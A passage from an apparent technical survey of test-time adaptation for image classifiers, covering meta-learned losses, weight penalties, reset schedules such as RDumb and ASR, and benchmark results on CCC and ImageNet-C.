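| House numbers to handwritten digits | 71.7% | 85.7% | 89.3% |
| VisDA-C | 41.9% | 55.9% | 61.6% |

Matching the adaptation loss to the training loss clearly helps over one pass through the test data, but it does not prevent collapse. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the matching loss is entropy, which can be minimized by confidently predicting the same class for every image. On the long CCC runs, the method's accuracy later fell below that of the source model.

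The theory of Wang and Wibisono supports the short-run advantage. In their two-class model with squared error, conjugate labels multiply the ratio of useful to irrelevant weight at every step by

1 + η‖μ‖² / (1 + ησ²),

where η is the learning rate, ‖μ‖ the distance of each class centre from zero and σ the spread within a class. With η = 0.1 and the other two equal to 1, the ratio doubles about every eight steps. With the logistic loss, the guaranteed ratio grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, for hard and conjugate labels alike, and the proof covers only data with no spread within each class. All of this assumes a starting classifier that does better than guessing.

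Their classifier has no bias term, so the model leaves out the effect of changing one during adaptation. If the four margins were the outputs of a classifier trained with squared error and a shared bias were added, the conjugate loss would shift that bias by the average output. In the first step the shift would be 0.75, enough to misclassify the dog.

### A consistency loss trained to agree with the labels

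*Improved Test-Time Adaptation for Domain Generalization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trains a loss by comparing gradients directly, without simulating an inner step. Its method, ITTA, computes an image's features z and mixes feature statistics to produce a second version z' with altered style. The loss is ‖f_w(z − z')‖, where f_w is a small network that determines which differences count.

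During training, each step updates the classifier and then f_w. The method normalises the gradients of the labelled loss and the consistency loss, then changes f_w to make them more alike. By the approximation given earlier, this serves much the same purpose as the outer loop. At test time, ITTA inserts new layers after each of the network's four blocks, trains only these layers on the learned loss, and then predicts.

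They tested ITTA on PACS, which has seven classes of object in four styles (paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches), by training on three styles and testing on the fourth. An 18-layer network trained with the same style mixing but no consistency loss scored 81.4%. Training with the consistency loss raised this to 82.8% before any adaptation. What adaptation added depended on which weights it changed:

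| Weights updated during use | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82.8% |
| New layers only | 83.8% |
| All weights of the feature extractor | 83.0% |
| Batch-normalisation parameters only | 82.4% |

More than half of the total gain therefore came from training. The same learned loss lowered accuracy when it was used to update the batch-normalisation parameters, so gradients that agree for one set of weights may not agree for another. A constant answer also still minimises the loss, because z equals z' when every image has the same features, and the loss is then as low as f_w allows.

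### From test-time training to learned starting weights

Learned starting weights grew out of test-time training, which *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019) introduced. The method trains a network jointly on classification and a side task, such as predicting rotations. At test time, it updates the network on the side task using the test image before classifying it. The basic version starts from the trained weights for every image. An online version keeps the updates, assuming that the shift stays the same or changes smoothly.

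Joint training makes the network good at both rotation prediction and classification, but it does not simulate the test-time update, so it does not test whether a step that improves rotation prediction also improves classification. Meta-learning adds this check by simulating the update during training.

In *Adaptive Risk Minimization* (ARM), Zhang, Marklund and colleagues (2020) divide the training data into groups, such as images from different users. Each training batch comes from one group and simulates a shift the model might meet later. ARM adapts the model to the batch without labels, scores the adapted model with labels, and adjusts the starting weights to improve that score. They report gains of 1 to 4 points over earlier methods on image tasks where the groups change.

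The advantage did not carry over to a broader comparison. Chen, Zhang and colleagues list results on five benchmarks, each of which holds out one style, source or location for testing. ARM averaged 56.7%, against 58.1% for ordinary training. Most of the gap comes from DomainNet, where ARM scored 29.9% and ordinary training 35.3%. These benchmarks have only a few training groups, perhaps too few to teach a network to adapt to a new one, but the comparison does not test this explanation.

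*MT3* (2021) combines the two ideas. Its inner loop uses BYOL, a self-supervised task in which a network learns to predict the features of one altered copy of an image from another. The outer loop adjusts the starting weights so that the network classifies well after the BYOL step. *MT3* compares joint training with meta-training, each with and without a test-time step, to separate the effect of the starting weights from that of adaptation. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on PACS, MT3 scored 82.6% and the older test-time training 83.0%. This difference is smaller than the variation between MT3's runs, so simulating the update gave no visible advantage there.

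*Meta-TTT* (2024) also changes the inner loss to discourage trivial solutions. It trains the model on confident images using their pseudo-labels. For uncertain images, it updates the shifts β of some layers to raise entropy and the other trainable parameters to lower it, which keeps entropy from falling unchecked. This safeguard stops working once collapse is complete, because the model is then certain about every image.

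### Two loops on one unlabelled image

*MetaTPT* (Lei, Du and colleagues, 2025) applies nested loops to vision-language models such as CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its features with those of short texts such as "a photo of a cat". An earlier method, test-time prompt tuning (TPT), replaces the fixed wording with adjustable numbers, called a prompt. TPT makes 64 altered views of each test image and adjusts the prompt to lower the entropy of the average prediction over the views with the most confident predictions.

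MetaTPT also learns how to alter the image. Its inner loop adjusts how each view is stretched, sheared and shifted so that predictions are confident and the views' average features stay near those of the original. A second set of views follows the first as an exponential moving average, which keeps the two sets different. The outer loop then changes the prompt so that the two sets give matching predictions and features.

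Both loops run at test time on a single unlabelled image. The outer loop uses no labels, so nothing penalises an update that lowers accuracy. The only firm protection is that the prompt is reset to its starting value for each image, so an error cannot carry over to the next.

Average accuracy over four variants of ImageNet was 57.2% for CLIP, 60.8% for TPT and 62.2% for MetaTPT. Updating the prompt and views in separate loops instead of together accounted for little of the improvement. For MMRL, the strongest of the four base models on ten other datasets, it raised average accuracy only from 68.8% to 69.3%. Restarting does not make each update safe. On EuroSAT, a satellite image dataset, MetaTPT lowered the accuracy of a model with prompts trained on ImageNet from 46.4% to 41.7%.

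### When the unsupervised gradient points the right way

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, turn agreement between gradients into a formal condition. They require that, for all weights within some distance of the starting weights,

∇ℓ · ∇L ≥ a‖∇L‖² − ζ,

where ℓ and L are the average unsupervised and labelled losses on the current data. The number a measures how strongly the unsupervised gradient follows the labelled one, and ζ allows for a systematic error.

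Under this condition, they bound the recovery time, the number of steps after a shift until the model's excess loss stays below a target ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Excess loss is the amount by which the model's labelled loss exceeds that of the nearby model with the lowest unsupervised loss. The bound grows with 1/a², so halving the agreement a roughly quadruples the recovery time. In a simulation with one trainable number and batches of 16, recovery took 19 steps at a = 0.2 and 322 at a = 0.05. Larger batches shorten recovery, while images that resemble their neighbours lengthen it because they add less information.

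The guarantee also needs the systematic error to be small:

ζ/(aμ) ≤ εδ/2,

where μ describes how steeply the labelled loss rises away from its minimum. This is strict. With a = 0.2, μ = 1, a target of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, ζ can be at most 0.0005. Zhou and colleagues write that no algorithm can guarantee recovery when the condition fails. Their theorems show only that the condition is sufficient for a simple gradient method, because their lower bound on recovery time stays finite when it fails.

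They also measured the agreement for Tent on ImageNet-C, using the true labels. They varied how strongly images of the same class arrive together.

| Stream | Measured agreement | Change in accuracy | Corruptions improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | +0.171 | +14.7 points | 15 of 15 |
| Weak correlation | +0.157 | +13.7 points | 15 of 15 |
| Stronger correlation | +0.090 | +3.6 points | 12 of 15 |
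| Strongest correlation | −0.028 | −12.7 points | 0 of 15 |

The sign of the agreement separates the cases where Tent succeeds from those where it fails here, but its size predicts little across datasets. Agreement was only 0.066 on CIFAR-10-C, where Tent gained the most (23.0 points), and 0.705 on CIFAR-100-C, where it gained 14.1 points. Correlated streams also distort Tent's batch statistics, which lowers accuracy even without gradient updates, so the table does not isolate the effect of the gradients.

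Training with a labelled outer loop penalises updates that raise the labelled loss. This encourages the gradients to agree, but only on the shifts it simulates, near the starting weights, and for as many steps as it simulates. A method that restarts for every image or batch stays within those limits on distance and number of steps, but one that keeps its updates can exceed them. In the four-image example, the entropy and labelled gradients on the bias agree at first, but by the fifth step the bias has passed 0.54, where the labelled loss is lowest, and the gradients point in opposite directions. The theory does not cover what happens next because it assumes that the weights stay in the region where the condition on the gradients holds. Restarting does not protect against a shift that training never simulated, since the gradients may disagree from the first step.

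### What learning in advance requires

Learning a loss or starting weights with labels requires the training images and control over training, which fully test-time adaptation rules out. Someone who downloads a finished classifier can use these methods only by training it again. Training also takes more computation, because the outer loop has to differentiate through a gradient step. ITTA avoids simulating that step but still needs one extra forward pass and three extra backward passes for each training update. Conjugate pseudo-labels are much easier to use if whoever released the model has published the formula of the original training loss, because they require nothing else.

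## Keeping the weights near the source model, and resetting them

Methods in the fifth family limit how far adaptation moves the weights from θ0, or undo the movement from time to time. These methods work with any loss that updates the weights, so many methods from other families include one as a safeguard. The mildest add a small penalty to the loss, and the strongest discards everything the model has learned during use.

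### What a pull does to good and bad changes

A model of a single weight shows the trade-off that all these methods face. Let d be the weight's distance from its source value, and suppose that accuracy on the new images is best at d = D. The useful part of the gradient then pushes the weight by D − d, which fades as the weight gets there. Wrong labels add a constant push e, and a pull of strength κ towards the source value adds −κd. The weight stops where the pushes cancel:

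d = (D + e) / (1 + κ).

The pull therefore shrinks the useful change and the error by the same factor. With D = 1 and e = 0.5, the weight stops at 1.5 without a pull, beyond the best value of 1. With κ = 0.5 it stops at exactly 1. With κ = 2 it stops at 0.5, which is as far from the best value as it was without a pull.

The case for a pull is stronger when errors grow with distance. If they add a further push of f · d, the weight settles only when f is less than 1 + κ, and keeps moving away if f is larger. A pull can therefore limit an error that would otherwise keep growing. But an operator without labels doesn't know these numbers and has to guess how strong the pull should be.

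### Penalties on distance

EATA adds a penalty on changes to important weights to its filtered entropy loss. The full loss is

w(x) · H(x) + λ Σ_i ω_i (θ_i − θ0_i)²,

where w(x) is the weight that the filters give the image, ω_i is the importance of weight i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Niu and colleagues used λ = 1 on CIFAR-10 and 2,000 on ImageNet, to bring the two parts of the loss to a similar size.

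The importance measure is the Fisher information, which EATA borrows from elastic weight consolidation, a method that helps a network keep old skills while it learns new ones. Calculating it normally takes labelled training images. EATA instead collects a few unlabelled images that resemble the training data, using a detector for unusual inputs, and takes the source model's top class ŷ as the label for each. It then averages the squared gradient of the cross-entropy over these Q images:

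ω_i = (1/Q) Σ_q (∂L(x_q, ŷ_q) / ∂θ_i)².

A weight with a large ω_i strongly affects predictions on ordinary images. The images the model is least confident about contribute most to ω_i. For the shared bias of a two-class model, an image predicted with 99% confidence contributes 0.0001, while one predicted with 60% confidence contributes 0.16.

If the four images from the earlier example (margins 2, 1, 0.5 and −0.5) were also used as the ordinary images, the importance of the bias would be 0.093. With λ = 1, entropy minimisation would push the bias to about 0.9 before the penalty stopped it, well past the 0.5 at which the model misclassifies the dog. With λ = 2, the bias would stop at about 0.37, and all four predictions would stay the same.

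EATA computes the importances once, before adaptation starts. Niu and colleagues used 2,000 images and found that 300 were enough for stable results. The penalty covers only γ and β, so it needs just 9.8 megabytes of extra memory on a 50-layer network.

In the long ImageNet-C run where Tent's accuracy fell to zero, EATA's accuracy on clean images, which the penalty is meant to preserve, stayed close to the unadapted model's. On the corrupted images, EATA averaged 48.0% without resets and 47.8% with a reset at each new corruption, so carrying the weights over did not lower its average accuracy across the 750,000 images.

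Later studies disagree about whether the penalty lowers accuracy. Press and colleagues ran EATA with and without it on sequences of the same length, in ten different orders. Accuracy was 43.8% without the penalty (ETA) and 41.8% with it, and they concluded that the penalty slows adaptation. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, repeated the comparison and found the opposite, with 43.6% without the penalty and 47.8% with it. On CCC-Hard, however, EATA reached 8.7% in Press and colleagues' runs but only 0.8% in Lim and colleagues' runs, below the source model's 1.3%. A weaker penalty in the 2026 runs would produce this pattern, with more gain on the easier stream and less protection on the hardest one, but neither paper tests that explanation.

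The penalty also fails on some networks. With a vision transformer, EATA scored 38.5% on CCC-Medium, below the source model's 42.0%, and Press and colleagues could not fix this by strengthening the penalty. This is possibly because EATA measures importance on ordinary images, and a weight that has little effect on those may matter much more on foggy ones.

*Shift-agnostic weight regularisation*, from Choi, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Test-Time Adaptation via Shift-agnostic Weight Regularization and Nearest Source Prototypes*, sets one penalty per layer according to how the layer responds to a change in the images. Before deployment, it runs labelled training images through the source model, along with copies that have altered colours or blur. For each layer l, it computes the cosine similarity between the two gradients and averages it over 1,024 images to get s_l. It rescales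 these averages so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, then squares them to give the layer's penalty w_l. Layers with averages of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 would get penalties of 1, 0.11 and 0. The term added to the loss is

λ Σ_l w_l ‖θ_l − θ*_l‖².

If a layer's gradient barely changes under blur, its function probably does not depend on the shift, so the penalty restrains its updates most. But θ* holds the weights from the previous update step, so the penalty discourages movement away from those weights without pulling them back to their source values.

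The penalty makes large learning rates usable. Choi and colleagues trained all the weights of a 50-layer network on severely corrupted CIFAR-100 images, using an entropy loss and a diversity term. The source model scored 39.7%. At a learning rate of 0.001, the adapted model scored 24.3% without the penalty and 62.2% with it. Reducing the learning rate tenfold instead of adding the penalty gave 60.6%, less than two points lower. Someone without labels might not find that lower rate, so being able to use the higher one still helps. The method needs labelled training images before deployment, and these tests went through each set of 10,000 images at most three times, too briefly to reveal slow drift.

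### Restoring some of the weights

For a layer with weights W and source weights W0, CoTTA's random restoration after each gradient step is

W_new = M ⊙ W0 + (1 − M) ⊙ W,

where ⊙ multiplies element by element and each element of M is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Wang, Fink and colleagues used p = 0.01, so a weight lasts 100 steps on average before it returns to its source value. About 37% of weights last longer than that. Press and colleagues describe the rate as 0.1% per step, which would make the average 1,000 steps.

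Restoration raised overall accuracy on the continual CIFAR-10-C sequence from 82.6% to 83.8%. It slightly lowered accuracy on the second and third corruptions, from 79.0% to 78.7% and from 74.0% to 73.4%, because the model lost some useful adaptation. It then helped on every later corruption by reducing accumulated error, most of all on contrast, the twelfth, where accuracy rose from 86.4% to 89.4%.

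Random restoration treats every weight alike. PETAL, which Brahma and Rai (2022) proposed in *A Probabilistic Framework for Lifelong Test-Time Adaptation*, uses Fisher information to choose which weights to restore. It also trains a student on labels from an averaged teacher, and its loss includes a term based on the distribution over weights inferred from the source data.

More careful selection did not make PETAL stable in long runs. On ImageNet-C repeated 20 times, Sójka and colleagues measured 36.8% accuracy with batches of 64, about twice the source model's 18.0%, but 3.9% with batches of 10. On a CCC-Medium run, where the source model scored 16.8%, PETAL scored 13.1% with batches of 64 and 0.5% with batches of 10.

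### Averaging with the source weights

ROID, which Marsden and colleagues proposed in 2024, moves all the trainable weights a little way back towards their source values as it adapts. The general form of such an average is

θ_new = mθ + (1 − m)θ0,

with m close to 1. With m = 0.99 and no further updates, a weight would return halfway to its source value in 69 steps.

Averaging moves every weight 1% of the way back to its source value, which reduces the average distance from the source weights by 1%. Over many weights, random restoration with p = 0.01 reduces the average distance by the same amount, because it moves 1% of the weights all the way back. However, random restoration leaves a mixture of adapted and source weights that never trained together, while averaging shifts the whole model smoothly.

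Lim and colleagues measured ROID's accuracy at 49.9% on CCC-Easy, 40.5% on CCC-Medium and 12.5% on CCC-Hard, compared with 33.9%, 16.9% and 1.3% for the source model. ROID also reweights images to keep predictions diverse, so these gains may not come from weight averaging alone.

CMF, another 2024 method, extends ROID by letting the stored source weights move towards the adapted ones. Compared with ROID's fixed anchor, this allows slightly more learning when the stream is manageable but gives much less protection when it is not. CMF scored within a point of ROID on the two easier levels of CCC, but only 0.9% on CCC-Hard. When Lim and colleagues repeated a short sequence of four corruptions 20 times, CMF reached 39.4% on the last repetition and ROID 38.0%.

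### A pull that strengthens as the model drifts

A penalty of fixed strength has to be weak enough to allow useful early changes and strong enough to stop later drift. PeTTA, which Hoang and colleagues proposed in 2024, adjusts the strength during use. In general form, its loss is

L_adapt + λ_t · R(θ, θ0),

where R measures the distance from the source weights and λ_t depends on how far the model has drifted. A squared-distance penalty with constant λ pulls twice as hard when the distance doubles. If λ_t were itself proportional to the distance, the pull would be four times as hard.

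PeTTA also changes how quickly its averaged teacher follows the student, keeps the predictions close to the source model's, and maintains a class-balanced memory. It needs statistics of the source features, which strict test-time adaptation rules out.

PeTTA is very steady but often learns little. On the four repeated corruptions, where the source model scored 3.1%, PeTTA scored 11.9% on the first pass and 12.4% on the twentieth, while ROID rose from 35.3% to 38.0%. Lim and colleagues also added to PeTTA a full reset every 1,000 steps, and its average over the three CCC levels barely changed, from 21.8% to 21.7%. Regular resets should have helped if accumulated errors were holding PeTTA back, so its restraint on adaptation is more likely the cause of its low scores.

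The approach works better on smaller problems. On CIFAR-10-C repeated 20 times, Sójka and colleagues measured 83.7% accuracy for PeTTA with batches of 64 and 83.8% with batches of 10, compared with 56.5% for the source model. On CCC-Medium, Lim and colleagues measured 22.6% for PeTTA over nine runs, above the source model, but Sójka and colleagues measured 13.4%, below it.

### Restarting every 1,000 steps

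RDumb resets the weights to θ0 every 1,000 steps, which is every 64,000 images with batches of 64. Between resets, the model adapts with EATA's loss and filters but without its penalty.

Press and colleagues chose the reset interval using ImageNet-C's four held-out corruptions. They joined the four sets at severity 5 in every possible order and repeated each sequence until the model had seen 750,000 images.

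| Steps between resets | 125 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 42.1% | 44.4% | 46.0% | 46.7% | 46.5% | 46.4% |

Resetting too often lowers accuracy more than resetting somewhat too late. Intervals of 500 steps or more gave similar accuracy. Press and colleagues did need labels to choose the interval, though the labels came from corruptions outside the main test.

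Restarts sacrifice little accuracy because the model adapts quickly with this loss. On the held-out corruptions, accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images, or 200 steps, and then fell more slowly than it had risen. A model that restarts every 1,000 steps therefore spends roughly a fifth of its time adapting again. Resets also make the method less sensitive to its other settings. When Press and colleagues raised the entropy threshold to 0.7 times ln C, which lets in many uncertain images, EATA's accuracy fell almost to chance on CCC, but RDumb's did not.

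The average does not show how much some resets lower accuracy. Lim and colleagues compared accuracy over the ten batches before and after each of RDumb's resets on CCC-Hard. About 40% of the resets lowered accuracy, by 11.6 points on average, while the rest raised it by 4.3 points. After a harmful reset, the model needed 214 batches on average to regain its earlier best accuracy, close to the 200 steps that Press and colleagues had found for adapting from scratch.

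### Restarting when the predictions change

A timetable takes no account of how the model is doing. Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, replaces the timetable with a test for sudden changes in the predictions. The entropy version keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the entropy H, and computes

z = |H − μ| / σ.

It resets when z exceeds a threshold k, preferably 2.5. A second version applies the same test to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current prediction and a reference representing earlier predictions. This version can detect a change in which classes the model predicts even when its confidence stays the same.

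Each version can use either a full reset or a soft one, θ_new = λθ0 + (1 − λ)θ. With λ = 0.5, a soft reset moves every weight halfway back to its source value. ROID uses the same weighted average, but a soft reset pulls the weights back much more strongly and happens only occasionally.

| Method on CCC-Medium | Fast changes | Medium speed | Slow changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 15.8% | 17.2% | 17.5% | 16.8% |
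| RDumb | 37.4% | 42.7% | 44.7% | 41.6% |
| Entropy test, full reset | 43.1% | 44.3% | 45.2% | 44.2% |
| Divergence test, full reset | 42.7% | 43.5% | 45.0% | 43.8% |
| Entropy test, soft reset | 40.2% | 40.6% | 44.3% | 41.7% |
| Divergence test, soft reset | 43.4% | 37.8% | 43.8% | 41.7% |

Mishra reports an average improvement over RDumb of 3 to 5 points, but the detailed results show 2.6 points for the best version of RDumb++ and almost none with soft resets. Most of the gain comes from the streams that change fastest. Each run used a million images, compared with 7.5 million in the full benchmark. Mishra also chose k on CCC-Medium itself, whereas RDumb's interval came from separate corruptions, which gives RDumb++ some advantage.

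The test also detects collapse imperfectly. Because it uses an absolute value, an unusually uncertain batch triggers a reset as readily as an unusually confident one. A slow collapse may not trigger a reset, because the running mean moves along with it.

### Adaptive and Selective Reset

Lim and colleagues base their resets on how concentrated the predictions are on a few classes. Their method, Adaptive and Selective Reset (ASR), averages the logits over each batch and turns the result into probabilities p̂ with softmax. The concentration is

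C_t = Σ_c p̂_c log p̂_c,

which is the entropy of p̂ with its sign reversed. For 1,000 classes, C_t is −6.9 when p̂ is even and 0 when one class has all the probability. In the four-image example, the average margin is 0.75 at first, which gives a concentration of −0.63. After the five steps that misclassify the dog, it is −0.50.

Averaging logits before the softmax gives confident images more influence than averaging probabilities does, and Lim and colleagues argue that confident images contribute most to collapse. When they averaged probabilities instead, accuracy on CCC-Hard dropped to 0.7%.

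ASR compares C_t with a running average C̄ of its own past values. It resets when C_t is greater than C̄_{t−1}, and otherwise updates the average:

C̄_t = μ C̄_{t−1} + (1 − μ) C_t.

The average starts at −log(α0 K), where K is the number of classes, and returns to this value after each reset. With α0 = 0.5 and 1,000 classes, it starts at −6.2, deliberately higher than a healthy model's concentration, so that the method does not reset at once. The average then moves towards the values it is averaging, and ordinary fluctuation is likely to push C_t above it eventually. ASR will therefore reset some healthy models.

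Lim and colleagues defend these unnecessary resets, arguing that any concentrated batch gives biased updates, so interrupting adaptation is useful even when the model has not gone wrong. In one experiment, they used a batch with evenly distributed classes to tell necessary resets from unnecessary ones. Lowering the threshold produced more unnecessary resets and raised accuracy. The running average also adjusts when some classes really are more common in the stream.

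When ASR resets, it restores only part of the network, starting from the output. The share of layers it restores is

r_t = r0 + λ_r (C_t − C̄_{t−1}), up to a maximum of 1.

For the 50-layer network, r0 is 0.5 and λ_r is 20, so the method resets at least half the layers, 70% when the concentration is 0.01 above its average, and all of them when it is 0.025 above. It starts from the output because earlier work on mislabelled training data found that damage appears there first. Averaged over the three CCC levels, always resetting all the layers gave 35.4%, always resetting the last half gave 37.9%, and the adjustable share gave 38.3%, so most of the gain comes from sparing the early layers.

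A penalty then helps the model recover what the resets erased:

L + λ_F Σ_i F̄_i (θ_i − θ̄_i)².

Here θ̄ holds averages of the weights from earlier periods of adaptation, and F̄ holds their Fisher information. Unlike EATA's penalty, this one pulls towards previously adapted weights. ASR averages the weights between resets equally, because the most recent ones are closest to failure. Lim and colleagues also tried delaying each reset until the concentration exceeded its average by 0.01, so that more damaged weights entered θ̄. Accuracy on the four repeated corruptions then fell from 41.6% to 38.1%.

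Both the penalty and the running average depend on φ, the share of images in the batch on which the adapted and source models predict different classes. The penalty's strength is λ_F = 5φ², and the average's momentum is μ = 1 − 0.15(1 − φ) for the 50-layer network. If the predictions differ on 90% of images, λ_F is 4.05 and μ is 0.985. A larger φ strengthens the pull towards earlier adapted weights and slows the change in the reset threshold.

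To compare reset rules fairly, Lim and colleagues added each one to ROID and ran it on the same stream at each CCC level.

| Reset rule added to ROID | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | 40.2% | 11.8% |
| SAR: all weights, when entropy is very low | 49.7% | 40.1% | 5.3% |
| RDumb: all weights, every 1,000 steps | 49.6% | 39.8% | 14.1% |
| DA-TTA: all weights, when the test data are far from the source data | 46.0% | 35.8% | 15.5% |
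| ASR, resets only | 50.7% | 41.7% | 19.4% |
| ASR, complete | 51.2% | 42.4% | 21.4% |

ASR is the only rule that improved all three levels. Lim and colleagues chose its settings using labels from 5% of the CCC-Hard stream in this table, but that does not seem to have inflated the result. Over all nine streams at each level, the complete method averaged 51.4%, 42.8% and 22.2%. Its advantage over RDumb was smaller on a vision transformer, where it scored 28.1% on CCC-Hard and RDumb scored 25.7%. ASR is also slower than ROID, taking 0.200 seconds per batch compared with 0.125.

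They also replaced ASR's timing with fixed intervals while keeping its other parts.

| Steps between resets | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.0% | 5.9% | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | 49.9% | 39.7% | 15.8% |
| 20,000 | 49.8% | 40.6% | 17.2% |
| 50,000 | 49.9% | 40.2% | 14.3% |
| Chosen by ASR | 51.2% | 42.4% | 21.4% |

The best fixed interval scores 1.4 to 4.2 points below ASR. The failure at 1,000 steps is weak evidence against RDumb, which resets all the weights at the same interval and scored 49.6% on the same CCC-Easy stream. The failure probably comes from combining frequent resets with ASR's partial restoration or recovery penalty.

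Fixed reset schedules work less well when conditions change at irregular times. In a version of CCC-Hard where each corruption lasted for a random period, adding RDumb to ROID lowered accuracy from 16.5% to 16.0%, while adding ASR raised it to 21.6%. Keeping part of what the model has learned also helps when earlier conditions return. On the four repeated corruptions, ROID with ASR improved from 35.7% accuracy on the first pass to 43.0% on the twentieth, while ROID with RDumb went from 35.6% to 35.8%.

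### How far a steady error can carry a weight

Some of these methods limit the distance from the source model, and others only slow the drift. To compare them, suppose that a wrong signal moves a weight by the same amount g at every step. With no protection, the weight is n · g from its source value after n steps. The table gives the farthest the same signal can move the weight under each rule, assuming plain gradient descent with learning rate α.

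| Method | Distance from the source value |
|---|---|
| Shift-agnostic regularisation | No limit, but slower movement |
| EATA's penalty | g / (2αλω), with no limit if ω is zero |
| Random restoration, p = 0.01 | 99g on average |
| Averaging, m = 0.99 | 99g |
| RDumb | 1,000g just before a reset |
| RDumb++ and ASR | No fixed limit, because a reset must be triggered |

PeTTA would also stop this weight from drifting further, at a distance that depends on how quickly its penalty grows. CMF would not, because its anchor follows the adapted weights. Under ASR, the layers nearest the input can drift furthest, because a reset reaches them only when the concentration rises well above its average.

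Keeping the weights near the source model does not guarantee accuracy, because a model can fail while its weights are still close. CoTTA's restoration limits how far every weight drifts, yet CoTTA's accuracy on CCC-Easy was less than half the source model's. Resetting the whole model can fail too. Lim and colleagues ran ROID on a very small vision transformer on CCC-Hard, and its accuracy was 0.1%, the same as guessing, whether they used no resets, RDumb's resets or ASR's. The same network scored 2.3% with ETA and no resets, so it could do better than guessing on these images. ROID must have broken the model soon after each reset, long before the next one was due.

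## The families on the same tests

Researchers usually compare a new method with a few others on a network, data stream and settings they choose, so scores from different papers are seldom comparable. A few studies have run methods from several families on the same tests. The table below shows what each family changes and how it guards against collapse to a constant prediction.

| Family | What it updates | Guard against collapse | Effect of the guard | What it needs |
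|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputed statistics | Means and variances in batch-normalisation layers | No loss to minimise | Entropy's feedback cannot start | Batch normalisation; about 32 or more images of mixed classes per batch |
| Entropy with filters (Tent, EATA, SAR, DeYO) | γ and β | Few trainable weights; dropping doubtful or repetitive images | Slows the drift; the constant answer stays a minimum | One gradient step per batch; extra passes for SAR and DeYO |
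| Changed entropy loss (diversity term, DSBR, ZeroSiam) | Mostly γ and β | A reward for varied predictions, class weights or a second output | The diversity term removes the constant answer as a minimum; the others steer away from it | Roughly balanced classes (diversity term) or a good estimate of predicted frequencies (DSBR) |
| Teacher–student | Often all weights | A teacher that changes slowly or not at all | A slow teacher delays the drift; a frozen one limits it | At least one extra forward pass, and 32 for some of CoTTA's images |
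| Meta-learning | A learned loss, or learned starting weights | Often a restart for each image or batch | A restart undoes each update | Usually labelled training images and control over training |
| Penalties and resets | Whatever the accompanying loss updates | A pull towards θ0, or a return to it | A penalty slows or limits the drift; a reset undoes it | Another family's loss; a few hundred ordinary images for EATA's penalty |

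Many named methods combine several techniques. EATA combines filtered entropy minimization with a penalty, RDumb combines the same filtered entropy minimization with resets, and CoTTA uses a teacher and restores randomly chosen weights. The tests therefore compare particular combinations rather than individual techniques. Meta-learning is almost absent because the tests start from classifiers that are already trained.

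### CCC and the 2023 ranking

In 2023, Press and colleagues tested nine adaptation methods on CCC with the same 50-layer network and batches of 64. Each CCC figure is an average over nine runs. The joined ImageNet-C sequence is ten times shorter, and its figures are averages over ten orders of the corruptions.

| Method | Joined ImageNet-C | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
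| Source model | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Test-batch statistics | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| Robust pseudo-labelling | 21.8% | 7.5% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Soft likelihood ratio with diversity term | 12.4% | 22.2% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| Conjugate pseudo-labels | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| EATA without its penalty | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
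| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Test-batch statistics, EATA and RDumb beat the source model at every CCC difficulty level. The other six methods scored below it on CCC-Medium and CCC-Hard. RDumb scored highest at every level, although it only adds restarts to EATA's filtered loss.

CoTTA and EATA without its penalty both beat test-batch statistics on the joined ImageNet-C sequence but scored far below them on the longer CCC-Medium test.

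The soft likelihood ratio method had lower average accuracy than the source model at all three levels, despite its diversity term. Its runs on CCC-Easy varied by 18 points, which suggests that some adapted well while others failed. For this network, conjugate pseudo-labels amount to entropy minimisation. Press and colleagues ran this method at four times Tent's learning rate, which may be why it did even worse than Tent.

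Several results changed when Lim and colleagues reran the benchmark in 2026. EATA without its penalty averaged 19.0% on CCC-Medium, slightly above the source model's 16.9%, whereas Press and colleagues had measured 1.1% for EATA without the penalty. Its runs varied by about seven points. Neither paper explains the difference, but it means that whether a method scores below the source model can depend on whose code is used. When Lim and colleagues added COME's loss to ROID, accuracy fell to about 0.1% on all three levels.

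Changing the network can also reverse a result. With a vision transformer, EATA scored 44.4% on the joined ImageNet-C sequence, above the source model's 40.1%. But it fell 3.5 points below the source model on CCC-Medium, and on CCC-Hard it scored 8.6% to the source model's 22.0%. RDumb beat the source model on both CCC levels, with 50.2% and 23.8%. Across the nine networks Press and colleagues tried on CCC-Medium, RDumb beat EATA on seven, by 4.5 points on average, and trailed by a quarter of a point on the other two. On CCC-Hard, however, RDumb lowered a small Swin transformer's score from 9.3% to 8.0%.

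Newer methods for vision transformers can also do well in mild conditions but worse than no adaptation in severe ones. In Lim and colleagues' 2026 tests, ranked entropy minimisation scored 66.2% on CCC-Easy and 58.0% on CCC-Medium, the highest of any method they ran on that network. On CCC-Hard it averaged 11.0%, below the source model's 14.8%, and its runs varied by about ten points. CMF fell from 51.5% on CCC-Medium to 1.8% on CCC-Hard.

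### Twenty repetitions, with large and small batches

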